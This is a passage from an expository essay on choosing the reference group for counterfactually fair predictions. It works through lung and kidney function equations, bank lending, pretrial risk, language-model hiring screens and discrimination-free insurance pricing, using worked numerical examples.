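| Workers with a moderate or severe impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Adults disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

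The firefighting figures count every adult exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters. The United States has only about a million active firefighters. The relative changes are more informative. Disqualifications would nearly double among Black adults and fall by about a quarter among White adults.

These changes are large even though the two sets of equations predict illness and death about equally well. If one person later fell ill or died and another did not, the chance that the first had the worse reading differed between the two sets by at most 1.1 percentage points for any outcome. As with FairPOT, a measure based on the order of the scores is little help in telling who crosses a cut-off. At the usual limit of normal, GLI Global generally identified more true cases and raised more false alarms among Black patients, and fewer of both among White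 and Hispanic patients.

*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites research in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality regardless of a patient's race. That is a good argument for judging everyone by the same norm, but it would support applying the Caucasian or the African American equation to everyone just as well as it supports using GLI Global.

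### When a lower reading helps

The more favourable reference group is harder to identify for kidney and lung readings than for bank loans, where applicants want higher scores. The readings are used in many decisions, and the same patient may benefit from a low reading in one decision and a high reading in another.

One candidate on the 2020 American waiting list for lung transplants was a 72-year-old Black woman with an FVC of 1.96 litres. This was 75% of the predicted value under the 2012 equations and 65% under GLI Global. Because the allocation system then gave priority to sicker patients, the lower percentage would have moved her up 150 places and shortened her expected wait by 4.6 weeks.

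If GLI Global lowered a firefighting applicant's FEV1 from 75% to 65% of the predicted value, the applicant would be disqualified, since the standard requires at least 70%. If the applicant were also a veteran with a service-related lung condition, the same change could raise their disability rating from 10% to 30% and so increase their benefits.

Even for a single decision, it can be unclear whether removing race helps or harms patients. Surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer when they interpreted lung function results with race-neutral equations. This could deny some patients an operation that would have cured them and spare others complications their lungs could not have withstood.

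Kidney estimates raise the same difficulty. A lower estimate can bring earlier diagnosis and treatment, but it can also rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with poor kidney function, such as the diabetes drug metformin. Under the 2009 equation, about 450,000 Black adults have an estimate below 30, the level below which doctors should not prescribe metformin. The number rises to 570,000 with the non-Black value and 490,000 with the refit. The refit raises estimates for non-Black patients, so some may miss a diagnosis and others may receive drugs their kidneys can't handle.

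This is a problem for rules that choose the reference by who benefits, such as Tang and colleagues' rule of picking the values that most help the least advantaged. The rule may give an answer for a single decision, but a laboratory reports one number without knowing everything it will be used for. Reporting a different number for each purpose would avoid the conflict, but the same lungs would then be called healthy for a job application and impaired for a disability claim.

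Changing the cut-offs is more promising. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) call for lung specialists to re-evaluate decisions based on thresholds, since every reference equation has limitations. A fire department could set its minimum in litres, based on how much air the work requires, and would then not need a predicted value. To see whether a patient's lungs are getting worse, doctors can compare new readings with the patient's earlier ones. Neither approach works for a first diagnosis, when a doctor has to decide whether a single reading is normal.

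## Averages of the groups as the reference

The refitted kidney equation and GLI Global both fall between the groups, at points that depended on who took part in the studies and on how GLI divided the participants. The statistical argument is stronger for the group-weighted average, which also lies between the groups and has the smallest squared error of all counterfactually fair predictions.

### The most accurate fair prediction

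Zhou and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. The background terms U must be independent of the attribute A, and once A is known, a person's features must determine U and U must determine the features. Let φ*(x, a) be the most accurate prediction without any fairness requirement, which is the average outcome among people with features x and attribute a. Let x′ be the features the same person would have had with the other attribute, a′. The most accurate fair prediction is then

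$$\varphi_{\text{fair}}(x,a) = \Pr(A=a)\,\varphi^*(x,a) + \Pr(A=a')\,\varphi^*(x',a')$$

The woman who scores 58 at the bank has a male counterpart who scores 68. Since 30% of applicants are women, both get 0.3 × 58 + 0.7 × 68 = 65.

To prove the result, take one latent rank u at a time. Suppose a share p of people belong to group 1 and the rest to group 0, and let m₁ and m₀ be the groups' average outcomes at that rank. A fair predictor has to give both groups the same number t, so its expected squared error at that rank is

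$$p(m_1-t)^2 + (1-p)(m_0-t)^2$$

plus random noise that no choice of t can reduce. The derivative is zero at t = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, which is the group-weighted average. The prediction at one rank doesn't restrict the prediction at any other, so solving each rank separately solves the whole problem.

The same p applies at every rank only because U is independent of A. If women were more common at low ranks, their outcomes would need more weight there. Zhou and colleagues show that the average is also best for yes-or-no outcomes if we replace squared error with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

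#### The cost of other weights

The bank can put any weight w on group 1's outcome. If the gap m₁ − m₀ is Δ, the prediction misses group 1's average by (1 − w)Δ and group 0's by wΔ. Fairness therefore adds an average squared error of

$$p(1-w)^2\Delta^2 + (1-p)w^2\Delta^2 = \Delta^2\left[p(1-p)+(w-p)^2\right]$$

Even with the best weight, w = p, fairness adds an error of p(1 − p)Δ², which Zhou and colleagues derive as the minimum for any fair method. Choosing a different reference adds a further (w − p)²Δ². If the gap varies with rank, Δ² is the average squared gap.

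At the bank, 70% of applicants are men and the gap is 10 points. To measure the errors in dollars, suppose a score is an applicant's percentage chance of repaying, and the bank breaks even on a loan at 60, gains $100 for each point above 60, and loses $100 for each point below. The table shows the results for 1,400 men and 600 women.

| Scores used | Weight on men's score | Added squared error | Loans | Profit |
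|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scores | – | 0 | 850 | $775,000 |
| Group-weighted average | 0.7 | 21 | 850 | $722,500 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 25 | 750 | $712,500 |
| Male reference | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | $700,000 |
| Female reference | 0 | 70 | 500 | $600,000 |

The bank earns more with the group-weighted average than with any other fair rule. It has to treat men and women of the same rank alike, so it does best by lending at exactly the ranks where the average applicant is profitable. The predictions are also right on average, which matters to an insurer whose premiums have to cover claims.

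The differences in profit are fairly small, though. The bank makes 3% less profit with the male reference than with the group-weighted average, and it lends to 150 more people. A bank with other reasons to prefer the male reference could reasonably accept that.

Zhou and colleagues tested their predictor on artificial data for which they knew every counterfactual. It had a lower error than two earlier methods that were equally fair. Both earlier methods predict from the background terms and should arrive at the same average with unlimited data, so the new predictor probably does better because it is easier to estimate. When the counterfactuals are themselves estimates, some unfairness returns, but Zhou and colleagues prove that it grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the estimated features.

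### The least distortion

Generali Lince and colleagues derive the same weights in a different way. They allow luck to affect a person's features. In their example, two students of equal ability may do different homework because one has a distracting neighbour. So at each level of ability, men and women each have a distribution of predicted grades.

Their method ranks a student among students of the same sex and ability. It then looks up the grade at that rank in each group's distribution and averages these grades, weighted by the groups' shares. The result is a barycentre, the distribution q that minimises

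$$\sum_a p_a \int_0^1 \left(q_a(u)-q(u)\right)^2 du$$

where $p_a$ is group a's share and $q_a(u)$ is its grade at rank u. The integral is the average squared distance that members of group a have to move to reach the new distribution, known as the transport distance. Minimising the sum at each rank is the same calculation as in Zhou and colleagues' proof, so at the bank the barycentre is again 37 + 40u.

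Choosing the distribution that distorts the groups least is not neutral, because the result depends on how the bank measures distortion. Squaring the distances gives the group-weighted average, and it makes one change of 10 points count as much as four changes of 5 points. If the bank minimises the plain average distance instead, the male reference is best, with an average change of 3 points against 4.2 for the group-weighted average. If the bank minimises the largest change to anyone's score, equal weights are best, because everyone moves by 5 points, while the group-weighted average moves women by 7.

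The bank could defend any of these measures. Squared error suits a bank whose losses grow faster than the size of its mistakes, and the largest change suits one that worries about complaints from individuals. Anyone who claims the average is the privileged reference therefore has to explain why squared error is the right measure of harm.

An older method, from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), maps each group to a "median" distribution, whose value at each rank is the median of the groups' values at that rank. The paper proves that this distribution minimises the sum of unsquared distances to the groups, with every group weighted equally regardless of size.

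In its invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75, so a man with 500 and a woman with 750 both get 625. With only two groups, however, total distance gives no reason to choose this midpoint, because any distribution between the two has the same total distance of about 150, as do the men's and women's own distributions.

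### Choosing the weights

#### Equal weights

When the mix of men and women may change, a good argument for equal weights is that they give the lowest worst-case cost. Setting w = ½ in the cost formula gives Δ²/4, or 25 at the bank, whatever the value of p. By comparison, as the share of men falls from 100% to 0%, the cost of the male reference rises from 0 to 100 and the cost of the female reference falls from 100 to 0.

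Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, use equal weights because their method is meant to work without knowing anyone's group. It queries a trained model twice, once with the attribute set to each value, and averages the two predictions. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they leave the person's other features unchanged.

Leaving the other features unchanged matters more than the choice of weights. In the version of the bank's model where sex also affects income, a woman loses 5 points directly and 5 through her lower income. Changing only the recorded sex removes the direct effect but not the 5 points lost through income, whatever the weights. Arévalo and Oliva prove that their predictions are independent of the attribute if the features are, but they acknowledge that this condition doesn't hold in their test data.

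On the Adult data, the method reduced the gap between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points for logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 for a random forest. The method is easy to apply and changed accuracy by less than half a point in both cases, but it removes mainly the direct effect of sex.

#### Weights from a target population

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) also averages two queries without changing the features. It weights the queries by the groups' shares in the target population, the people the model will make predictions about. If the bank's records are 70% men but its future applicants will be half men and half women, the bank should weight the queries equally, which gives 35 + 40u. Keeping the 70/30 weights would raise the added squared error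 from 25 to 29.

They can leave the features unchanged because they assume that the link between the attribute and the outcome is "purely spurious". Under this assumption, once A is known, only features that A does not affect carry information about the outcome. An accurate model then ignores the features that A affects, so those features don't need to be recomputed.

Anthis and Veitch also give a reason to expect the fair prediction to be accurate. Suppose a bank has records only for people who chose to deal with it, and both their finances and their race influenced that choice. That choice may create a link between race and repayment in the records. Anthis and Veitch prove that the fair predictor that is most accurate on such records is also the most accurate of all predictors in a population without the selection. The same holds if the outcome also affected who got into the records, provided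 the overall share of positive outcomes stayed the same.

They tested this by adding an artificial protected attribute and several kinds of bias to the Adult data. When the outcome affected who was in the data, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary predictor on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%).

This is a strong case for fair predictions where it applies, but it is little help in choosing a reference. In both kinds of selection, the attribute has no effect on the real outcome, so there is one correct level to predict, as with the accident rate in the red-car example. But at the bank, sex affects the outcome, and each sex has its own level.

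#### An average value at prediction time

When a formula leaves out a protected attribute, postcodes, credit scores and other variables can act as proxies for it, and banning them all would make predictions much worse. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes including the attribute when fitting the formula, then giving everyone its average value when making predictions.

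The employer pays men 20 plus 3 per year of experience and women 14 plus 3 per year, and employs equal numbers of each. The best formula without sex was 14.6 + 3.3M, where M is years of experience. Pope and Sydnor's method first recovers the true formula, 20 + 3M − 6A, where A is 1 for women and 0 for men. It then sets A to 0.5 for everyone, which gives 17 + 3M. A year of experience is again worth 3, and the gap in average pay between men and women is 12 instead of 13.2.

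Any fixed value of A would remove this proxy effect equally well. In a linear formula, the average value has the advantage of keeping average predicted pay at its actual level of 41.

#### White defendants' coefficients for everyone

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, compare an average reference with a single-group reference. They want to predict defendants' pretrial risk without using race directly or through proxies. Their "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm includes race when fitting the model, then gives every defendant the average value of race when predicting. Their "minorities-as-whites" algorithm fits the model to white defendants only and applies its coefficients to everyone.

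They tested both algorithms on data from New York City, and both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. This is good evidence that proxies for race had raised Black defendants' predicted risk. It doesn't show that either reference is better, since both algorithms improved on the same flawed alternatives.

Yang and Dobbie's idea of race neutrality doesn't settle the choice either. Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* quotes their definition, which rules out using "information stemming from membership in a racial group". Giving every defendant the average value of race reveals no one's membership, and neither does giving every defendant the white value.

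If race only adds a constant to predicted risk, the two algorithms rank defendants identically. Their rankings can differ if the same inputs predict risk differently for different groups. For example, if the police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, a prior arrest is weaker evidence about a Black defendant. A model fitted to white defendants would then give too much weight to Black defendants' arrests. Applying one group's coefficients to everyone can therefore disadvantage the other group, even when the aim is to give that group the more favorable treatment.

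#### Reporting both values

A lender that can't settle on weights could report a range. In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) construct prediction sets, which are sets of outcomes that contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They measure how badly each possible outcome fits the model's predictions for the person and for the person's counterpart, then take the mean, maximum or minimum of the two measurements.

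All three rules produce counterfactually fair sets because swapping the person with the counterpart doesn't change the result. None of them requires the groups' shares. At the bank, if misfit is the distance from the predicted score and the set has to cover everyone, the mean and the maximum both give applicants of rank 0.7 a range of 58 to 68. This range accurately reflects what the data imply, but it includes the cut-off of 60, so the bank still has to decide whether these applicants get a loan.

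#### Midpoints inside language models

Language models that screen job applications present the same choice. They represent text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found directions in the activations that distinguish Black from white candidates and women from men. They moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction. Their reason was practical, since setting the position to zero left some models unable to give valid answers. Zero isn't neutral here, just as deleting the terms with A from the pay formula wasn't. In one model, the midpoint nearly eliminated a gap of 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and no remaining gap in any test exceeded 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points,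 depending on the model. But Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint over zero, not over either group's own average, so their results are no evidence that it is better than those averages.

### Three meanings of "in between"

Bothmann and colleagues allowed the reference to be "something in between" men and women. Even after a bank has chosen the weights, this phrase can mean at least three things:

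- Averaging quantiles: give each person the average of the two groups' values at their rank, then make a prediction from it.
- Mixing populations: put both groups in one pool, and give each person the value at their rank in the pool.
- Averaging predictions: make a prediction from each group's value, then average the predictions.

Averaging quantiles and averaging predictions give the same result in a linear model, but different results when the prediction is a curved function of the features.

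Suppose a lender has equal numbers of men and women. Men's incomes, in thousands of dollars, are 60 + 40u, and women's are 20 + 40u. The chance of repaying a loan is (income/100)², whatever the borrower's sex. Mixing the populations gives incomes spread evenly from 20 to 100, or 20 + 80u.

| Reference | Income at u = 0.25 | Chance of repaying | Income at u = 0.75 | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
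| Men | 70 | 49% | 90 | 81% |
| Women | 30 | 9% | 50 | 25% |
| Averaged quantiles | 50 | 25% | 70 | 49% |
| Mixed populations | 40 | 16% | 80 | 64% |
| Averaged predictions | – | 29% | – | 53% |

If the lender requires a 50% chance of repayment, it approves 23% of applicants when it averages quantiles, 30% when it averages predictions and 37% when it mixes populations. An applicant of rank 0.75 gets a loan under the last two methods but not the first.

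Each version has an advantage. Zhou and colleagues prove that averaging predictions is the most accurate version. Mixing populations preserves the overall distribution of incomes, so the lender approves the same number of people as before at any cut-off. This would suit a lender with a fixed budget that doesn't want to adjust its rules. Averaging quantiles gives everyone a single income that a loan officer can inspect, but in this example it underestimates the average chance of repayment by 4 percentage points. Mixed incomes also have a range of 80, while averaged incomes have a range of only 40. GLI's pooled and averaged predictions probably differed in spread too.

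Pope and Sydnor use another version, which gives everyone an average value of A. Suppose a logistic model, which adds up the effects of its inputs on the log odds, gives a man a 90% chance of repaying and his female counterpart a 50% chance. Averaging the predictions gives 70%, but setting A halfway between the sexes averages the log odds and gives 75%. An instruction to "use the average" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what to average.

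### Objections to the accuracy argument

#### The outcomes may be biased

Zhou and colleagues' theorem assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose instead that the bank's scores are loan officers' judgements, and that the officers underrate women by 10 points. The correct target is then 40 + 40u, so the male reference is right and the group-weighted average is 3 points too low for everyone. If the officers instead overrate men by 10 points, the female reference is right and the group-weighted average is 7 points too high. The recorded scores are the same in both cases, so no measure of accuracy based on them can distinguish the two.

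This is a realistic concern. Generali Lince and colleagues write that the grades in their student example reflect systemic bias, yet their barycentre is the fair prediction closest to the best predictions of those grades. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on the first-year law school grades that Kusner and colleagues considered biased.

Anthis and Veitch have no accuracy theorem for data with wrongly recorded outcomes. When they added such errors to the Adult data, the fair predictor was 82.0% accurate on the correct outcomes, better than the ordinary predictor's 80.3% but well below the 86.7% they achieved by training on correct outcomes. Averaging the groups removed the difference between them but did not correct the errors.

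A defender of the average can reply that many outcomes are not matters of judgement. A borrower either repays or doesn't, and a lender that ignores the difference will lose money. This is a good answer for a lender that wants to forecast repayment, but a weaker one for someone who thinks unfair pay causes women's lower repayment rates and wants to know what the rates would be if pay were fair.

Another reply is that averaging limits the expected error when we don't know which group's scores are wrong. If exactly one group's scores are right, and π is the probability that it is the men's, the expected squared error is smallest when men's scores get weight π. This supports an average, but its weights are probabilities that have no particular connection to the groups' sizes. A bank that is 90% sure its officers underrate women should use 39 + 40u, whether men are 70% of its applicants or 20%.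 Economists who use an average wage structure to estimate what pay would be without discrimination need a similar argument for their weights.

#### The weights change with the population

Under group weights, a person's score depends on who else applies. An applicant of rank 0.7 gets 67 at a branch where 90% of applicants are men, and 63 at a branch with equal numbers of men and women. If the share of women among the bank's applicants rises from 30% to 50%, everyone's score falls by 2 points, and applicants with ranks between 0.575 and 0.625 no longer get loans, even though nothing about them has changed.

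The weights can also make past exclusion look irrelevant or even helpful. If discrimination discourages women from applying, their low scores get less weight in the average, so the women who still apply receive higher scores.

The bank can keep the weights stable by fixing them in advance, for example at the groups' shares of the national population or at one half each. Fixed weights are easier to defend to an applicant, and at the bank equal weights add only 4 to the squared error. With more than two groups, however, equal weights have the drawback that splitting or merging groups changes the result, as it would have for GLI.

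A lender has a legitimate reason to weight the groups by their shares among its own applicants, since those applicants determine its profit. But an applicant who loses a loan because more women applied has no reason to think the decision was fair just because the weights serve the lender's interests.

#### The average describes no existing group

At the bank, men of rank 0.7 have a score of 68 and women of that rank have 58, so nobody of that rank has the average score of 65. Critics can say that the average replaces two real treatments with an invented one. If the bank averages records instead of predictions, the record is invented too. An applicant whose male counterpart owns a home and whose female counterpart rents would get a value of 0.7 for home ownership, where 1 means owning and 0 means renting. The model was trained on real applicants, none of whom has such a record, so its prediction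 may be unreliable. Averaging predictions avoids this problem because the bank gives the model only the records of possible applicants.

This is not a very convincing objection to the average score itself, because the male reference also gives the woman a score that no woman of her rank has now. A fair target is a decision about how to treat people, and it doesn't have to match how anyone is treated already.

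The objection is stronger when people respond to the treatment. An employer that pays men $3,000 and women $2,000 per year of experience knows how many experienced men stay at the higher rate and how many experienced women at the lower one. But it has never paid anyone $2,500, the average of the two rates. Moving everyone to that rate would cut the experienced men's pay, and the employer has no direct evidence of how many of them would leave.

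## Choosing the reference so that insurance premiums cover claims

Premiums have to cover claims, so the overall level of an insurer's predictions matters. If premiums based on one reference bring in too little money and those based on another bring in too much, the need to break even might single out a reference between them.

### The discrimination-free price

Let μ(x, d) be the expected claim of a customer with ordinary features x, such as mileage, and protected attribute d, such as sex. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose estimating μ(x, d) from records that include d, then averaging over d:

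$$h^*(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d)$$

The weights P\*(d) are a reference distribution, and they have to be the same for every x. Putting all the weight on men gives everyone men's rates.

Suppose half of a car insurer's customers are women. Of the women, 80% drive little, and of the men, 20% do. The expected claims are:

| | Low mileage | High mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 200 |
| Men | 150 | 300 |

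Each customer's best-estimate price is the figure in this table, so it depends directly on sex. EU law prohibits both this and indirect discrimination by sex.

The insurer could instead leave sex out of its model. The expected claim given mileage alone is

$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

where P(d | x) is the share of group d among customers with features x. Low-mileage customers are 80% women, so they pay 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110. High-mileage customers are 80% men and pay 280. Driving a lot doubles the expected claim for either sex, but it multiplies this premium by more than 2.5, because high mileage is also evidence that the customer is a man. If the driving habits of the two sexes were reversed, the premiums would be 140 and 220, and the model would understate the effect of mileage.

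Lindholm and colleagues demonstrated the problem with neural networks and 100,000 simulated health insurance customers. In the simulation, 80% of smokers were women. When they trained the networks without sex as an input, the networks predicted a higher cost of birth-related claims for smokers, although smoking had no effect on those claims.

The discrimination-free price avoids this because P\* does not vary with x. Equal weights give premiums of 125 and 250, so high mileage again costs twice as much as low mileage.

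*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the price as removing the direct and indirect causal effects of the attribute. That is true only if "indirect" refers to one variable acting as a proxy for another. The method doesn't change anyone's mileage, so if being a woman leads someone to drive less, she still pays less. In path-specific terms, the method treats the path through mileage as fair.

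### How the weights affect income

Any weights that don't vary with x satisfy the definition, and Lindholm and colleagues call the choice of P\* "potentially arbitrary". But the choice strongly affects the insurer's income. Claims average 120 for women, 270 for men, and 195 overall.

| Premiums | Low mileage | High mileage | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex left out | 110 | 280 | 195 |
| Women's rates for everyone | 100 | 200 | 150 |
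| Men's rates for everyone | 150 | 300 | 225 |
| Equal weights | 125 | 250 | 187.5 |
| Weight of 0.6 on men | 130 | 260 | 195 |

If premiums leave out sex, their total matches total claims. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) note in *Insurance Pricing* that this is generally true of premiums set to expected claims given x. Weighting men and women equally, which here matches their shares of the population, leaves the insurer 7.5 short per customer. With weight w on men, average premium income is 150 + 75w, so only w = 0.6 exactly covers average claims of 195.

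#### Why population weights can fall short

The bank's group-weighted average did match its average score, because men and women at the bank hold each rank equally often. Men and women don't drive each mileage equally often. Let M be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let δ(x) be the gap between men's and women's expected claims at mileage x. With population weights, the shortfall per customer is

$$E[\mu(X,D)] - E[h(X)] = \mathrm{Cov}(M, \delta(X))$$

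The gap between the sexes is 50 at low mileage, where 20% of customers are men, and 100 at high mileage, where 80% are. The covariance is therefore 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) × 50 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 100 = 7.5. Population weights underweight men's rates at high mileage, where the gap is largest.

The shortfall disappears if the gap is the same at every mileage. Lindholm and colleagues prove this for any formula that adds a term for x to a term for d. In that case, the need to break even and the accuracy argument support the same population weights.

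The balancing weight, E[Mδ(X)]/E[δ(X)], is men's share of customers when each customer counts in proportion to the gap in claims at their mileage. It therefore depends on how that gap varies with mileage as well as on the number of men.

In practice the correction may be small. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health portfolio in which 85% of smokers are women, and women claim more often than men with the same smoking habits. Switching from a price that leaves sex out to one with population weights lowers women's share of the total cost from 47.8% to 45.7%. The new prices cover 110.77 of the 112 claims. Raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% would cover them all. In the simulated portfolio of 100,000 customers, the shortfall was only 0.2%.

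#### Other reasons for choosing weights

Lindholm and colleagues also give a causal argument for population weights. If sex is the only common cause of mileage and claims, h(x) is the average claims cost the insurer would see if it could set everyone's mileage to x. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of mileage, but it describes an imaginary portfolio in which men and women drive equally far, so there is no reason to expect the resulting premiums to cover the real portfolio's claims. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls population weights the "most natural choice" but accepts that others can be justified, for example to make total premiums match total claims.

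Sometimes the data restrict the choice of reference group. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that records whether customers have a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so the insurer can't estimate what a man with that degree would claim, and only the female reference gives a price for everyone. If some customers also have a degree from a boys' college, no reference gives a price for everyone, and the insurer has to drop the degree information or make assumptions about claims for the missing combinations of sex and degree.

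### Correcting the total

An insurer can also keep its chosen weights and adjust the premiums afterwards. Lindholm and colleagues describe three corrections and say that there is "no canonical way" to choose:

- **Add the same amount to every premium.** This assumes that all customers should share the shortfall equally, whatever their risk. If the correction is a reduction, some low-risk customers could end up with negative premiums.
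- **Multiply every premium by the same factor.** This assumes that customers with higher premiums should bear more of the shortfall. It keeps the ratios between premiums.
- **Change the weights.** The insurer picks the balancing weights closest to the population's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This assumes that population shares are the right starting point. When the original weights bring in too little, it generally raises premiums most for customers whose expected claims depend most on the protected attribute.

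With two groups, at most one weight usually balances, so closeness to the population plays no part. With three or more, there can be many. Suppose that charging everyone group A's rates would bring in an average of 100, group B's 200 and group C's 300, and that claims average 200. Using only B's rates balances, and so does putting half the weight on A and half on C. To choose among such weights, the third correction sets

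$$P^*(d) \propto P(d)\,e^{\beta\zeta(d)}$$

where ζ(d) is the average income if everyone paid group d's rates, and β is the number that makes the total balance.

Sometimes no choice of weights makes premiums equal claims. Suppose men's expected claims were 150 at either mileage and women's were still 100 and 200. Premiums would average 150 whatever the weights, but claims would average only 135. The insurer would have to use one of the other corrections.

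#### Balanced premiums can still differ

In the original example, the insurer can start from any reference and then correct the total. All the premiums in this table bring in 195 on average.

| Starting point and correction | Low mileage | High mileage | Average paid by women | Average paid by men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rates, plus 45 | 145 | 245 | 165 | 225 |
| Equal weights, plus 7.5 | 132.5 | 257.5 | 157.5 | 232.5 |
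| Men's rates, minus 30 | 120 | 270 | 150 | 240 |
| Any of these rates, scaled to balance | 130 | 260 | 156 | 234 |

When the insurer scales the premiums, the choice of reference makes no difference, because men's rates are 1.5 times women's at every mileage. If men's and women's rates instead differed by the same amount at every mileage, adding a constant to the premiums would cancel the choice of reference. In both cases, fixing the insurer's total income works like fixing the number of loans at the bank, where the level shift had no effect on who was approved.

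If the insurer adds a constant in this example, the choice of reference still affects what customers pay. Depending on the reference, the difference between what men and women pay on average ranges from 60 to 90, and a low-mileage customer pays between 120 and 145. Balance fixes the average premium at 195, but charging everyone 195 would also balance, so the insurer needs another reason to choose how to divide the cost.

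Lindholm and colleagues separate estimating the total from dividing it among customers. They argue that the insurer may use sex in the first step, because discrimination can arise only in the second. They also note that a shortfall in the discrimination-free prices isn't necessarily a problem, since insurers often use such prices only to compare customers, and set the overall level separately. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the case for choosing P\* by balance, because an insurer that can set the level separately doesn't need the reference to do so.

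### Stricter forms of balance

Requiring balance in parts of the portfolio, as well as in total, would narrow the choice of reference further. Two papers from 2026 study such conditions.

#### Matching each group's costs

In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) consider an insurer that sorts customers into classes and charges one premium per class. Each premium is the average expected cost of the class plus a surcharge or minus a rebate, and these adjustments must average zero. They ask whether such premiums can achieve "exact compensation", where each protected group pays on average what its members are expected to cost. A weaker target is "group neutrality", where every group overpays or underpays by the same average amount.

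Their illustration has three protected groups of equal size, with expected costs averaging 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. When the insurer sorts customers into four classes by cost, the group with the lowest costs overpays by 0.20 on average and the group with the highest underpays by 0.23. Surcharges and rebates of up to 0.70 make each group's average premium equal its average cost. This is impossible with only two classes, because two premiums can't match the costs of all three groups.

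Hansen and colleagues then change the reference population, the people over whom the surcharges and rebates must average zero. A regulator might choose future customers, for example, instead of current ones. If the groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of this population, the insurer with four classes can no longer achieve exact compensation. The cheapest group's overpayment now has more weight, so customers overpay by 0.06 on average. Surcharges and rebates can't change this average because they must average zero themselves. The insurer can still achieve group neutrality, with every group overpaying by 0.06.

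The obstacle is partly a matter of accounting. The earlier premiums would still match each group's costs, but they no longer qualify because their surcharges and rebates now average −0.06. Recalculating the class averages for the new population would make the premiums qualify again. The average is also tiny next to premiums of about 100. Still, the example shows that a balance requirement must specify the population it applies to.

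Matching each group's costs has a more serious drawback when those costs depend on the protected attribute itself, which they don't in this illustration. In the mileage example, premiums have to average 120 for women and 270 for men, so the insurer must charge 70 for low mileage and 320 for high mileage. These premiums would cover claims whatever the share of women among the customers, as long as each sex's driving habits stayed the same. But low-mileage men would pay less than half of their expected claims of 150, and mileage would stand in for sex even more than it does when the insurer leaves sex out.

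#### Matching costs at every mileage

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, change the probabilities in the insurer's model just enough that a small proportional change in the protected attribute would no longer affect the premium. They require the new probabilities to leave expected claims the same at every value of x, so that customers with some features don't subsidise those with others.

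Expected claims average 110 at low mileage and 280 at high mileage. So if the premium is the expected claim, the condition gives the same premiums as leaving sex out, and mileage is again a proxy for sex. Miao and Pesenti leave this kind of indirect discrimination to future research.

Their method can give a different result when the premium includes an extra charge for the risk of large losses. In a simulation with 40% women, they set the premium at the expected loss plus 0.2 times the average of the worst 10% of losses. For the riskiest customers, the new premium was higher than the best-estimate premiums of both sexes, so it could not be a weighted average of the two. They also plotted a "discrimination-free" premium, but their formula weights the sexes by their shares among customers with the same x, so the comparison does not test the price that Lindholm and colleagues proposed.

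The method also sets a reference implicitly, through the numbers used to code sex. Miao and Pesenti code women as −1 and men as +1. If the expected claim is linear in this code, and we set aside the condition on expected claims, the premium is insensitive to sex only when the average code is zero, which requires equal weights on women and men. With codes of 0 and 1, the same requirement would put all the weight on the group coded 0, as deleting the terms with A did in the pay example. Miao and Pesenti acknowledge that such codes are often arbitrary.

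### Balance under present conditions

Even when only one weight makes premiums cover claims, it may stop doing so if customers leave. With a weight of 0.6 on men, high-mileage women pay 260 although their expected claims are 200. Suppose they all move to an insurer in a country that allows pricing by sex. The remaining customers pay 188 on average but claim 194, so the weight on men has to rise to 0.69. Low-mileage women, who were already paying 130 for expected claims of 100, now pay 135. Lindholm and colleagues warn of this kind of adverse selection, in which overcharged customers leave. They add that cheaper cover for dangerous drivers could lead to worse driving, which would also change the claims.

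Claims can also reflect unfair treatment outside the insurer's control. Suppose a health insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, and pays an average of 300 a year for men and 200 for women only because doctors offer women fewer of the tests they need. An average premium of 250 covers current claims. If doctors treated women as they treat men, claims would average 300, which is the average premium when men are the reference group.

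## What wages would be without discrimination

Economists have argued since the 1970s about what people would earn in a labour market without discrimination. Nobody has records of such a market to check their answers against, whereas an insurer can compare its premiums with actual claims. A convincing answer would be a strong reason to prefer one reference value, because people who want to remove the effect of sex or race often want to give everyone what they would have had without discrimination.

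### Splitting a wage gap

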